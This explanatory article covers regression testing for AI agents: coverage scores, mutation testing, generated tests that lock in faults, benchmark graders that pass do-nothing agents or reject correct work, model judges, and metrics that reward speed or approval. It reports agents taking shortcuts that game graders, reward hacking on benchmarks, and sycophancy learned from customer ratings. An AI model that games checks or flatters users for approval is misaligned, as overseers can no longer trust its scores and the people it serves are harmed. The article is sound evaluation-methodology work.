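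The state score also depends heavily on λ, which the team has to estimate from earlier tests. Nine states give a score of 16% when λ is 50 and 63% when λ is 9. Bhardwaj describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a team needs to have tested the agent well to know how much testing is enough.

Boundary coverage measures whether some trial used each tool parameter at or near its lowest and highest values, such as a refund of one cent or of exactly $100. Model coverage matters when a company lets its customers choose among several models, and it is trivial for the shop, which uses one.

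Bhardwaj combines the five parts as a geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, so a zero in any part makes the total zero. The refund agent scores 57% overall with λ at 50 and 75% with λ at 9. He also proposes releasing a version automatically only if the suite passes and overall coverage reaches a minimum. If the shop set that minimum at 70% and the suite passed, a person would have to review the release if the shop had guessed λ at 50, but not if it had guessed 9.

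### Every tool covered, most combinations untested

Of the five parts, tool coverage is the easiest to reach and to misread. The refund agent has three tools, which look up orders, check identity and issue refunds. Suppose its behaviour when it calls one of them can also depend on five circumstances:

- whether the customer's identity is unchecked, confirmed or rejected;
- whether the item was at full price or on sale;
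- whether the customer has already had a refund on the order;
- whether the session has been continuous or the customer has come back after a long break;
- whether the previous tool call succeeded or timed out.

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations of tool and circumstances. If all 40 tasks involve full-price items, no earlier refund, a continuous session and working tools, the suite can test at most nine of these combinations, or about 6%, even though its tool coverage is 100%.

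Some of the 144 combinations may be impossible, and many will make no difference to the agent, so the shop shouldn't try to test them all. Four extra tasks, one for each missing circumstance, could trigger most faults that depend on only one of them, and six more would cover every pair. A list of untested circumstances is more useful than a percentage because it shows which tasks to write next.

Real use can also show which gaps matter most. Bhardwaj points out that a team can calculate coverage from recordings of past sessions without paying for new runs. The shop could compare the combinations in its recorded sessions with the nine in its suite. If those nine account for 95% of sessions, the gap is small for now, but it is large if customers often return after a break.

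Bhardwaj claims that, under mild assumptions about where the faults are, suites with higher coverage on every part can be expected to find at least as many faults. He says his experiments support this, but for the relevant 5,250 trials he reports only token counts, costs and response times, with no coverage scores or count of faults found. He describes experiments with deliberately planted regressions as still in preparation. The claim is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that raising this coverage score makes an agent suite better at detecting regressions.

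### Planting faults to test the tests

If the shop deleted every grader from its suite, all five coverage scores would stay the same. The suite would still exercise the same behaviour but could no longer detect anything wrong with it. Ordinary tests can also miss faults in the code they run. In Du and colleagues' study, many test runs executed a planted fault and still passed.

Mutation testing uses planted faults to measure how well a suite detects them. It works as follows:

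1. An engineer, or more often a program, makes a copy of the software with one small change, called a mutant.
2. The engineer runs the tests that pass on the original software.
3. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived.
4. After repeating this with many mutants, the engineer divides the number killed by the number that some test could have killed. The result is the mutation score.

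Suppose the shop's payment tool has a rule that if a refund is greater than $100, it becomes $100. The shop tests this with refunds of $60 and $150, which together cover every statement and branch. One mutant replaces "greater than" with "less than", so the tool refunds $100 for the $60 kettle and a test fails. Another changes the condition to "greater than $101", so a refund of $100.50 is paid in full. Neither test uses an amount above $100 and up to $101, so both pass and the mutant survives.

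A third mutant replaces "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". At exactly $100 it sets the refund to $100, which changes nothing, so no test can fail on it and pass on the original. Engineers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score. The suite killed one of the other two mutants, so its mutation score is 50% despite full branch coverage. In practice the score is approximate because no general method can identify every equivalent mutant.

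### What three Python libraries' tests detected

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted 60,780 mutants in three widely used Python libraries: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (IBM's quantum computing framework) and pandas (data analysis). These are ordinary software, not agents, so the figures show how much a mature test suite can miss even without an agent's randomness.

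The researchers chose 145 merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers propose for a project. They altered operators, constants and return values in the functions each pull request had modified, and in other methods of the same class. Of the altered versions that the existing tests could run on, the tests detected 58.6% in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. These rates probably understate how well the suites work overall, because the study included only pull requests whose changes the existing tests did not fully cover.

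Charoosaei and colleagues don't explain why the rate for pandas is so low, but the main reason is unlikely to be equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave the same as the original code. The researchers had a language model try up to eight times to write a test that passed on the correct code and failed on the surviving mutant. The model succeeded for 72.3% of the survivors in pandas, compared with about 41% in each of the other libraries. If the score counts only mutants that some test has killed, it rises to 78% for SciPy and 74% for Qiskit, but only to 21% for pandas.

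The average may also be low because all 45 pandas pull requests came from the part of the library that reads and writes files. Such code tends to have many formats and options, and a test that calls a function with its usual settings can miss a fault that appears only with unusual ones. Some file formats also need optional packages, and a test that doesn't run because a package is missing can't kill a mutant. A few large, poorly tested classes could also have pulled down the average, because when one method changed, the researchers planted mutants in all the class's other methods too.

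These explanations are guesses. The researchers have released the records of every test run, so someone could calculate the rate for each pull request and see which guess fits. The 16% applies only to code around 45 changes in one part of pandas, so it shouldn't be used to grade the whole library.

### How generated tests can lock a fault in

An obvious response to low coverage is to have a language model write more tests. Charoosaei and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when a model does this for code that already contains a fault. They took the mutants that the existing tests missed but that some test could kill, and treated each as a faulty change a developer was about to merge.

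The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the code before the change, the faulty code after it, and the differences between the two. They asked it to write a test for the changed lines and let it revise the test for up to six turns, until the test passed and covered those lines. The model never received the correct code. They then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version.

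| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault: fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault: passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak: passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid: fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The weak tests are further evidence that coverage doesn't guarantee that a test will detect a fault. They ran the lines that the pull request had changed, but passed whether or not the planted fault was present. Some may never have reached the fault, since the researchers also planted faults outside those lines.

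Tests that enforce a fault are worse than no tests. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so a normal call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passes only if the call raises this error. A developer who fixes the fault will see the test fail and have to work out whether the code or the test is wrong.

Charoosaei and colleagues give two reasons for this. A model given only the faulty code may treat the code's behaviour as correct. Tools that generate tests also usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they revise or discard the tests that would have revealed a fault. The table includes revealing tests only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after six turns. A normal tool would have kept only the enforcing and weak tests, of which 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced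 the fault.

These faults can last. The researchers followed each enforcing test through as many as 49 later pull requests, putting the same fault into each new version of the code. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end, and most of the rest dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests later failed for 36.3% of the faults in SciPy, but for only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas. The low rate at which other tests exposed the faults is more worrying than the persistence, which is not very surprising because a test and the code it matches will usually keep matching until somebody changes one of them.

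The study's percentages apply only to code that already contains a fault. They are also harder to generalize because the faults were artificial and the simulated developer accepted every test without reading it. A stronger model might more often flag the code as possibly faulty, although Charoosaei and colleagues think the problem comes from the way these tools work. They also cite a study by Konstantinou and colleagues in which generating tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%.

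A team can make the same mistake with an agent by recording what the current version does and using the recordings as the expected results. If the refund agent already pays cash for sale items when the team records it, the expected result will be cash, and a later version that correctly offers store credit will fail. Charoosaei and colleagues advise developers to check expected values against a specification or a description of the intended change. For the shop, that means writing the expected result from its refund policy before looking at what the agent did.

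### Planting faults in an agent

Bhardwaj has adapted mutation testing to agents. Since much of an agent's behaviour comes from text and settings, his mutants change those instead of program code:

- **Prompt:** replace a key word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, insert irrelevant text or delete an instruction.
- **Tools:** remove a tool, change the order of the list or put misleading information in a tool's description.
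- **Context:** cut the input short, add irrelevant documents or change the order of the documents.
- **Model:** use a different model of similar ability, or an older or weaker one.

Deleting instructions is probably the most useful of these for finding missing tasks. If the refund agent's prompt has 20 instructions, the shop can delete them one at a time and run the suite on each of the 20 mutants. If the suite still passes, either the agent didn't need the instruction or the suite doesn't test the behaviour it was meant to produce. The shop would then find that the sentence about sale items was untested before anyone deleted it by accident.

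This takes 20 × 120 = 2,400 trials. Bhardwaj suggests using only the most informative types of mutant and stopping each comparison as soon as the result is clear. In his example, keeping 30% of the types and halving the trials per comparison reduces the total number of trials by 85%. However, the team learns nothing about the types of fault it no longer plants.

An agent's results vary from run to run, so one failed trial isn't enough to kill a mutant. Bhardwaj counts a mutant as killed if the overall verdict on a task changes, if the pass rate changes by a large and statistically significant amount, or if the distribution of outputs or actions shifts significantly. That definition is too generous for a team that releases versions on pass rate alone. If a mutant makes the agent call twice as many tools but every trial still passes, Bhardwaj's definition counts it as killed, even though the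 team's release check would pass. The team should therefore score mutants by the same rule it uses for releases.

A surviving mutant also doesn't always mean the suite is weak. If "summarise" in the prompt is replaced with "condense", a good agent should behave the same, and the suite should pass. Bhardwaj wants a suite to distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. However, his score excludes only mutants whose outputs have the same distribution as the original's, and even a harmless change of wording can alter that distribution.

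According to Bhardwaj's formula, a suite that kills a share τ of the mutants has at least a τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)) chance of detecting a real regression of size δ, where δ₀ depends on the average effect of a single mutation. A suite that kills 80% of the mutants would therefore have at least about a 51% chance of detecting a regression of size δ₀. The formula assumes that a suite that detects simple faults will also detect the complicated ones that contain them. Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has tested this assumption for agents on a large scale, so the 51% is at best a rough guide.

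None of his operators changes the agent's control logic, where many harness bugs arise. Cutting the context short can imitate the effect of some of these bugs. But a suite might kill that mutant in an ordinary session and miss a real bug that shortens the context only after a long break. Killing the mutant shows that the graders can detect the damage, but the suite also needs a task that triggers the bug.

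### A compiler that accepted invalid programs

Mutation testing and code coverage are also limited to what already exists. If nobody wrote a necessary check, a coverage report can't show it as untested and an engineer can't mutate it.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe a case of this in *SpecBench*, a benchmark for coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a program of 186,000 lines, under continuous human supervision. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and it should reject code that breaks the rules of the language. The project developed the compiler against the torture test suite of GCC, a widely used compiler. That suite contains more than 900 C programs, and Zhao and colleagues report that the new compiler passes all of it.

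Zhao and colleagues then ran the compiler on their own tests. It passed 97.8% of 46 tests of individual language features, which the benchmark normally shows to the agent, and 83.3% of 299 held-out tests, which it normally hides. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. It accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, a `break` statement outside any loop, and an attempt to store the text "hello" in a numeric variable. The torture suite checks that correct programs give correct output but, as the researchers point out, never checks whether incorrect programs produce errors.

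The 83.3% pass rate understates the problem. The 299 held-out tests consist of 150 programs from the torture suite, 88 that combine several language features, and 61 that check for errors. The project had used the torture suite during development, so those 150 tests were not really held out for this compiler. If it passed all of them, it passed about 66% of the other 149. Zhao and colleagues also report a pass rate above 97% for valid programs that combine features, so the compiler would have passed only 11 to 13 of the 61 error tests, or about a fifth.

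Zhao and colleagues count the difference as reward hacking, their term for doing well on visible tests without meeting the real requirements. That seems harsh here, because there is no sign that Claude or its supervisors tried to exploit the tests. The suite had no tests for one part of a compiler's job. Adding more programs of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, however many features they combined, but one program with a misplaced `break` would have exposed part of it.

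The refund agent's suite could have the same gap. If every customer in the 40 tasks is entitled to a refund, an agent that refunds anyone who asks can pass them all. The suite's tool coverage would be complete, and deleting the rule about late returns from the prompt would not make any task fail. To find the gap, the shop would have to go through its refund policy and write tasks in which the agent should refuse a refund.

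## Graders that accept wrong behaviour

Suppose the shop adds ten tasks in which the agent should refuse a refund. The simplest grader compares the payments database before and after each trial, and passes the agent if nothing has changed. This grader passes an agent that looks up the order and explains the rule on late returns, but it also passes one that crashes before reading the customer's message. If someone later breaks the refund tool, the pass rate on these tasks will not fall and may rise.

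### The agent that did nothing

The same problem affects τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. The customer might want to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% a GPT-4o agent scored. In another 2% of the tasks, the grader searches the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that pastes the whole database into its reply passes those too and reaches 40%.

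Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a trial if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven benchmarks failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. These counts don't reflect the size of the errors, which varied widely. The error was at most 5.2% in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, but an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without solving anything. The two categories also overlap. Zhu and colleagues discuss τ-bench's do-nothing agent under task validity, but they list the checks that τ-bench violates under outcome validity.

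The original benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, has the same fault. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested its graders on 146 airline and banking tasks. Each task was run with the reference solution, an agent that does nothing, harmless variations on the reference, and near-misses that skip one required step or get one value slightly wrong. On 89 tasks the grader judged all of these correctly. On 33 it rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught 53% of the near-misses on average. The remaining 24 were all airline tasks in which the right solution changes nothing in the database, and on 23 of them the do-nothing agent earned full marks.

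The near-misses matter more for regression testing. Someone will probably notice an agent that has stopped answering, but an agent that has started to skip one step looks normal, and on those 33 tasks it has about an even chance of passing.

### Side effects and skipped steps

A grader that compares end states can't detect anything that doesn't affect the part of the state it compares. The refund agent might check the customer's identity only after paying, or promise her the money by the wrong date, and the refund record would look the same. It might also issue the right refund but delete her saved address, which a grader that checks only refunds would miss. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing things that should stay the same as well as things that should change.

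The transcript contains more, but the agent wrote much of it. In one τ²-bench banking task, a customer asks whether she qualifies for a rebate, and the agent must verify her identity and record the verification in the database. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and removed the recording step. The official grader rejected the altered run, but a grader written by a coding agent accepted it because the conversation still showed the banking agent asking for identity details and the customer giving her date of birth. Under the researchers' proposed rule, graders can't use the transcript to override the database on any requirement the database can settle. They can still use it for other requirements, such as asking the customer to confirm before paying.

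*SLBench* (2026) tests whether agents follow the logic of written instructions. It checks files, command histories and repository changes, and fails a run only if it finds positive evidence of an unsafe outcome. This rule is meant to avoid penalising an agent for merely mentioning a risk, but it also lets an unsafe step pass if the step leaves no evidence.

### Unit tests that check too little

Coding benchmarks usually count a task as solved if the agent's patch passes a fixed set of unit tests. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate tasks for it and discarded 68.3%. A year later, Yu and colleagues wrote additional tests and found that the original tests for 26 of the 500 tasks had accepted wrong patches. Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 positions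 on the leaderboard were incorrect as a result. A few faulty tasks could affect this many positions probably because each task is worth only 0.2 percentage points, and agents next to each other on a leaderboard are often only a few tasks apart.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 runs in which patches by frontier models had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each run, a language model listed the requirements in the task prompt, looked for any that the patch might violate, and wrote tests for them. A new test counted against a run only if the reference solution passed it, the agent's patch failed it, and another model call confirmed that the prompt required the behaviour. By this standard, 1,545 of the runs (34.4%) violated their task's requirements.

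| Benchmark | Passing runs audited | Share that violated the task | Share of all runs solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to let programmers assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. Its patch started writing the new values into the list before it had read them all. That works when the new values come from a separate list, which is the only case the official tests covered. If a programmer assigns a list to its own reverse, the patch overwrites values it hasn't read yet, and the list ends up with the wrong contents.

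The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the violations. The combined rate for the other four benchmarks was 19%. A language model also decided what each prompt required, and those requirements are often debatable. However, Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in DeepSWE with a simpler method. They removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patch, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete patch still got full marks. They considered DeepSWE's graders the strongest of those they examined.

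Even a patch that does what the task asked may be unfit for use. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked whether project maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-generated patches and would have rejected about half of those that passed. daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure of the main function as reasons.

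People are inconsistent graders too, and METR (a research organisation that evaluates AI systems) allowed for this. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that the researchers slipped human patches of known quality into the review as a baseline. The estimate of one half is already adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. It describes agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that got one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise a patch after criticism. METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on agents' abilities. Still, a new version of a coding agent could write much worse code, or break unrelated features more often, without scoring lower on these tests.

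### Scripts that check for a sign of success

When no standard test fits, teams write a grading script for each task. These scripts often check for something that usually accompanies success. CVE-Bench, a benchmark on breaking into websites, includes an attack that makes a database pause by running a SLEEP command. The grader only looked for the word SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5%.

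Zhang and colleagues found similar faults in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. For 27 of 82 tasks, they ran an example that the grading script misjudged, usually by scoring it too high. The script for a task on processing transaction records compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to output that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another script graded a statistical analysis of survival times by searching the program's text for five patterns, and passed a version that replaced the survival times with random numbers.

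Sometimes an agent gets a correct result through a shortcut that makes its score misleading. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks for such shortcuts and found evidence of them in 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab, one of the 15. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. The agent submitted the best solution, which is public and uses 60 comparisons, and showed no sign of having searched for a design itself. The grader gave it the full score of 1.0.

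Where Shao and colleagues had a score for the same task without the shortcut, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00. Most runs had no such comparison, so this range shows how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is. Whether full credit was wrong depends on what the user needs. Someone who just wants a good sorting network should be happy with the published one, but a later version of the agent could lose its ability to design anything new and still pass this task.

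### Model judges

Language models can grade answers that no script could, such as a polite explanation of a refund policy. But a model that grades only from the conversation can't verify that what the agent wrote is true.

Judges also make mistakes when they have everything they need. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark on using tools, has a single model judge that compares answers with a list of factual claims. Zhang and colleagues gave it answers of known quality for 500 tasks:

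- On 72 tasks it changed its verdict when it graded exactly the same answer twice, at temperature zero.
- On 47 tasks it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer.
- Its instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off. It failed numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed numbers that were 6% off on 40.

A team can measure how well a judge agrees with people, but the plain percentage is misleading when most trials pass. If people pass 90% of trials, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

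κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that passes everything, both are 90%, so κ is zero.

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no statistic of this kind. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share in the whole literature could differ. He notes that Cohen's κ suits exactly two fixed raters who grade every item. A panel of three or more that gives pass or fail verdicts needs Fleiss' κ, and a panel with missing ratings needs Krippendorff's α. He proposes a minimum α of 0.80 for any score that decides whether a system is deployed.

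How much models and people agree depends heavily on the question. Caban had three language models classify the same 55 papers he had classified himself. The four raters reached an α of 0.834 on whether a paper reported any suitable statistic. When they judged whether the statistic fitted the study's design, the share of papers each rater found faulty ranged from 61% to 84%.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on its harness, the software that runs the model. Zhang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.2, in eight different harnesses and had each produce a checker that picks the better of two responses. A checker scored a point only if it matched the human preference whichever response came first. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 93% on 75 pairs from one benchmark, and from 61% to 98% on 51 coding pairs from another. The samples are small, and some harnesses may have failed to produce a checker at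 all. Still, a team that updates the harness may change how its evaluations are graded, even if it keeps the same judge model.

High agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right. Three judges that see only the conversation can all accept a false claim that a refund has been paid.

### How a new judge can cancel a regression

Suppose the agent's true success rate is *p*, and the judge passes a share *s* of good trials and a share *f* of bad ones. The pass rate on the dashboard is then

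observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

The old refund agent succeeds in 90% of trials. Its judge passes 95% of good trials and 20% of bad ones, so the dashboard shows a pass rate of 87.5%. The shop then releases a new version that succeeds in 80% of trials. In the same week, it switches to a newer judge model with a more lenient rubric, which passes 98% of good trials and 45% of bad ones. The dashboard now shows 87.4%, although the agent fails twice as often.

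The shop can avoid this by changing only one thing at a time. Before switching to a new judge, it should have that judge grade the old agent's stored transcripts. The new judge would give the old agent 92.7%, and the drop to 87.4% would be visible.

A regression would still look smaller than it is, because under the formula the dashboard shows any change in the true rate multiplied by *s* − *f*. With the new judge that factor is 0.53, so a ten-point loss looks like a loss of about five. With the old judge the factor was 0.75. Passing bad work and failing good work both shrink the measured loss in the same way.

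### Graders that reject correct work

Tests taken from real software projects often fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro, explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, not to accept any valid solution, so a patch that fixes the problem differently can fail. An earlier OpenAI audit, published in February 2026, examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

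That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If those tests reject every correct solution except the reference, an agent that solves every task in its own way scores about 84%. It can score higher only if it happens to choose the expected form or saw the published fix during training.

Scientific benchmarks have the same problem. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. One task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader looks for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Several rounds of expert review had missed this, perhaps because people who know the intended answer don't notice what the instructions leave out.

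Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate websites and desktop programs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, they re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Grader rejected correct work | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
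|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

WebArena marked one agent as failing even though it had correctly listed the five posts the task asked for. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The rates for single benchmarks are rough, since 21.7% represents only five runs, and no errors in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate above 10%. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they couldn't measure how often these benchmarks pass wrong work. Yao and colleagues re-examined only passes, so their corrected scores still count wrongful failures as failures and may be too low.

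Graders that fail correct work can also mislead the people who build the tests. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on using coding agents to revive old software, lists 28 defects in its own graders, 24 of which caused them to reject correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

A grader that is too strict also hides regressions. Suppose four of the shop's 40 tasks reject correct work every time. A perfect agent then scores 90%, below the 95% threshold, so the shop lowers the threshold to 85%. Those four tasks can't reveal a regression because they fail both before and after it. If someone later repairs their graders but leaves the threshold at 85%, the agent can fail six tasks and still pass the suite, compared with two under the original threshold.

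Random rejections make the score noisier, which can hide a regression. If the graders reject 10% of good trials at random, a perfect agent passes 108 of 120 trials on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3 trials. If a regression then makes the agent fail all three trials of one task, its score falls by another 2.7 trials on average, which is less than one standard deviation. With accurate graders, the score would fall from 120 to 117, and the loss would be noticeable because a perfect agent would always score 120.

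### Repairs and their costs

The cheapest way to find graders that accept wrong behaviour is to run every task with an agent that does nothing. For the shop, this means 40 trials and no calls to a language model. Any task that this agent passes needs a stricter grader. On a refusal task, the grader could also require the agent to look up the order and give the customer the right reason. The shop can then take a correct run for each task, delete one step at a time, and check that the grader rejects the result, much as Zhang and colleagues did. Once someone has written the correct runs, a program can produce the faulty ones.

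Declaring the end state takes more work because someone has to specify, before the agent runs, what each task must change and list every acceptable result. For the sale item, that might be one $60 store credit and no cash refund. If the list omits a valid result, the grader will fail an agent that did the task correctly. The list also needs revision whenever the policy or the environment changes. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld and lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

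Checking for unwanted changes means comparing the whole database before and after the agent runs, with a list of fields that may differ, such as timestamps. The comparison takes very little computation, but somebody has to maintain the list, and a harmless change to any field missing from it will cause a false alarm. The grader should also recalculate any figures the agent reports. In a chip-design task, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* has the grader calculate the total wire length from the layout and compare it with the agent's figure.

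Language models can help find bad graders, but the cost varies widely. Tu and colleagues spent less than $15 to have five models compare the instructions, reference solution, grader and environment for each of 50 biology tasks, although an expert still had to decide which reported defects were real. Auditing each passing run costs far more, about $9 per run going by the figures Yao and colleagues give for three of their benchmarks. Their cheaper method audits a few runs per task and applies the resulting tests to the rest. It cut the cost by 85% and found 72% of the violations, but the full audit confirmed only half of its rejections.

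Narrow questions are easier for a model to answer. In *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark without hidden tests, two model judges look for empty patches, weakened tests and new tests that pass regardless of what the code does, without having to decide whether the patch is correct.

Having a model write the graders from scratch is riskier. Zhang and colleagues tested several systems for doing this on GLM-5.2, using Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The best system's graders accepted only 52% of the reference solutions, and some of the other systems produced no working grader for many tasks. A team that replaced lenient graders with these would mostly be exchanging wrong acceptances for wrong rejections.

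Human review costs the most per trial, and someone has to keep doing it. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding conversations, had researchers read runs after each batch and add newly discovered problems to their checklist, which took about one person-day per batch. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the physicist who wrote each task explained the strongest agent's failures, and a second group checked the explanations. The reviewers found that nine of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures.

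A shop with a simple refund policy needs less expertise and can review a random sample of trials. The sample should include both passes and failures, and the reviewer shouldn't know the grader's verdicts. Reading 60 passing trials at five minutes each takes five hours. Finding no wrong passes among them would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the agent's passes are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% would require reading about 300 passing trials and finding no wrong passes, which would take 25 hours.

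## Metrics that reward speed or approval over correctness

A regression can go unnoticed even with good tasks and accurate graders if the team's metric counts it as an improvement. This is most likely when the metric includes something easier to measure than correctness, such as speed, cost or customers' approval.

### Why teams measure speed, cost and approval

Speed, cost, and customer approval are much easier to measure than correctness. The harness can time every trial, and the model's provider charges by the token, so speed and cost are known as soon as a trial ends. A single database query counts the support tickets the agent has closed, and customers click thumbs-up or thumbs-down for free. To measure correctness, somebody has to write graders and check them, and people may disagree about the right answer. Some mistakes are discovered only weeks later, such as when a customer notices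 that her refund never arrived.

Speed is also easier to measure precisely. Suppose the refund agent takes 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and succeeds in 90% of trials. Over 120 trials, the standard error is about 3 seconds for the average time and about 3 percentage points for the success rate. If a new version averages 30 seconds and succeeds in 84% of trials, the gain in speed will be obvious, but the drop in success rate might be due to chance.

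Training on customer ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but OpenAI still says the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, since the customer may click it when the agent promises a refund, before any money arrives. Customers also like getting refunds they aren't entitled to. Suppose 80 of 100 customers are entitled to a refund, and 90% of the people who get one approve of the agent, compared with 20% of those it turns down. An agent that follows the policy gets 76% approval, while one that refunds everybody gets 90% but pays 20 people by mistake.

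### A combined score that hides a loss

Teams that want a single number for a release decision can add several measures together with weights. Suppose the shop uses

score = 0.7 × success + 0.3 × speed,

where success is the share of trials that succeed, and speed falls evenly from 1 for an instant answer to 0 for one that takes 100 seconds. The two versions then compare as follows.

| Version | Success | Speed | Score |
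|---|---|---|---|
| Old (60 seconds) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75 |
| New (30 seconds) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.588 + 0.21 ≈ 0.80 |

The score goes up even though the failure rate rises from 10% to 16%, a 60% increase. The graders mark these failures correctly, and only adding the parts of the score together hides the loss. At the new speed, the success rate could fall to 77% before the score dropped below its old value.

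The weights seem to put correctness first, but their effect depends on how the shop scales each measure. If the speed score reached zero at 300 seconds instead of 100, the two versions would score 0.80 and 0.90 for speed, and the overall score would fall from 0.87 for the first to about 0.86 for the second. Probably nobody thinks of the time limit as a decision about correctness, but it determines which version looks better.

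The two effects are easier to compare in dollars. At 1,000 requests a day, the new version saves customers about 8.3 hours of waiting and causes 60 more failures. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) values users' time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. At that rate, the time saved is worth about $280 a day, or $4.66 for each extra failure. The new version is worth having only if an extra failure costs less than that. A bad gift suggestion might, but one mistaken refund for a kettle costs $60.

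### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account of when a substitute measure can mislead. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a policy is a rule for choosing actions and J(π) is the reward that policy π can expect to collect. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

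J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The two measures rank π and π′ in opposite order. The old and new versions of the refund agent can serve as the two policies. If the shop cares about 0.95 × success + 0.05 × speed, the new version lowers the true value from about 0.88 to 0.83 while raising the shop's score, so the score is a hackable proxy.

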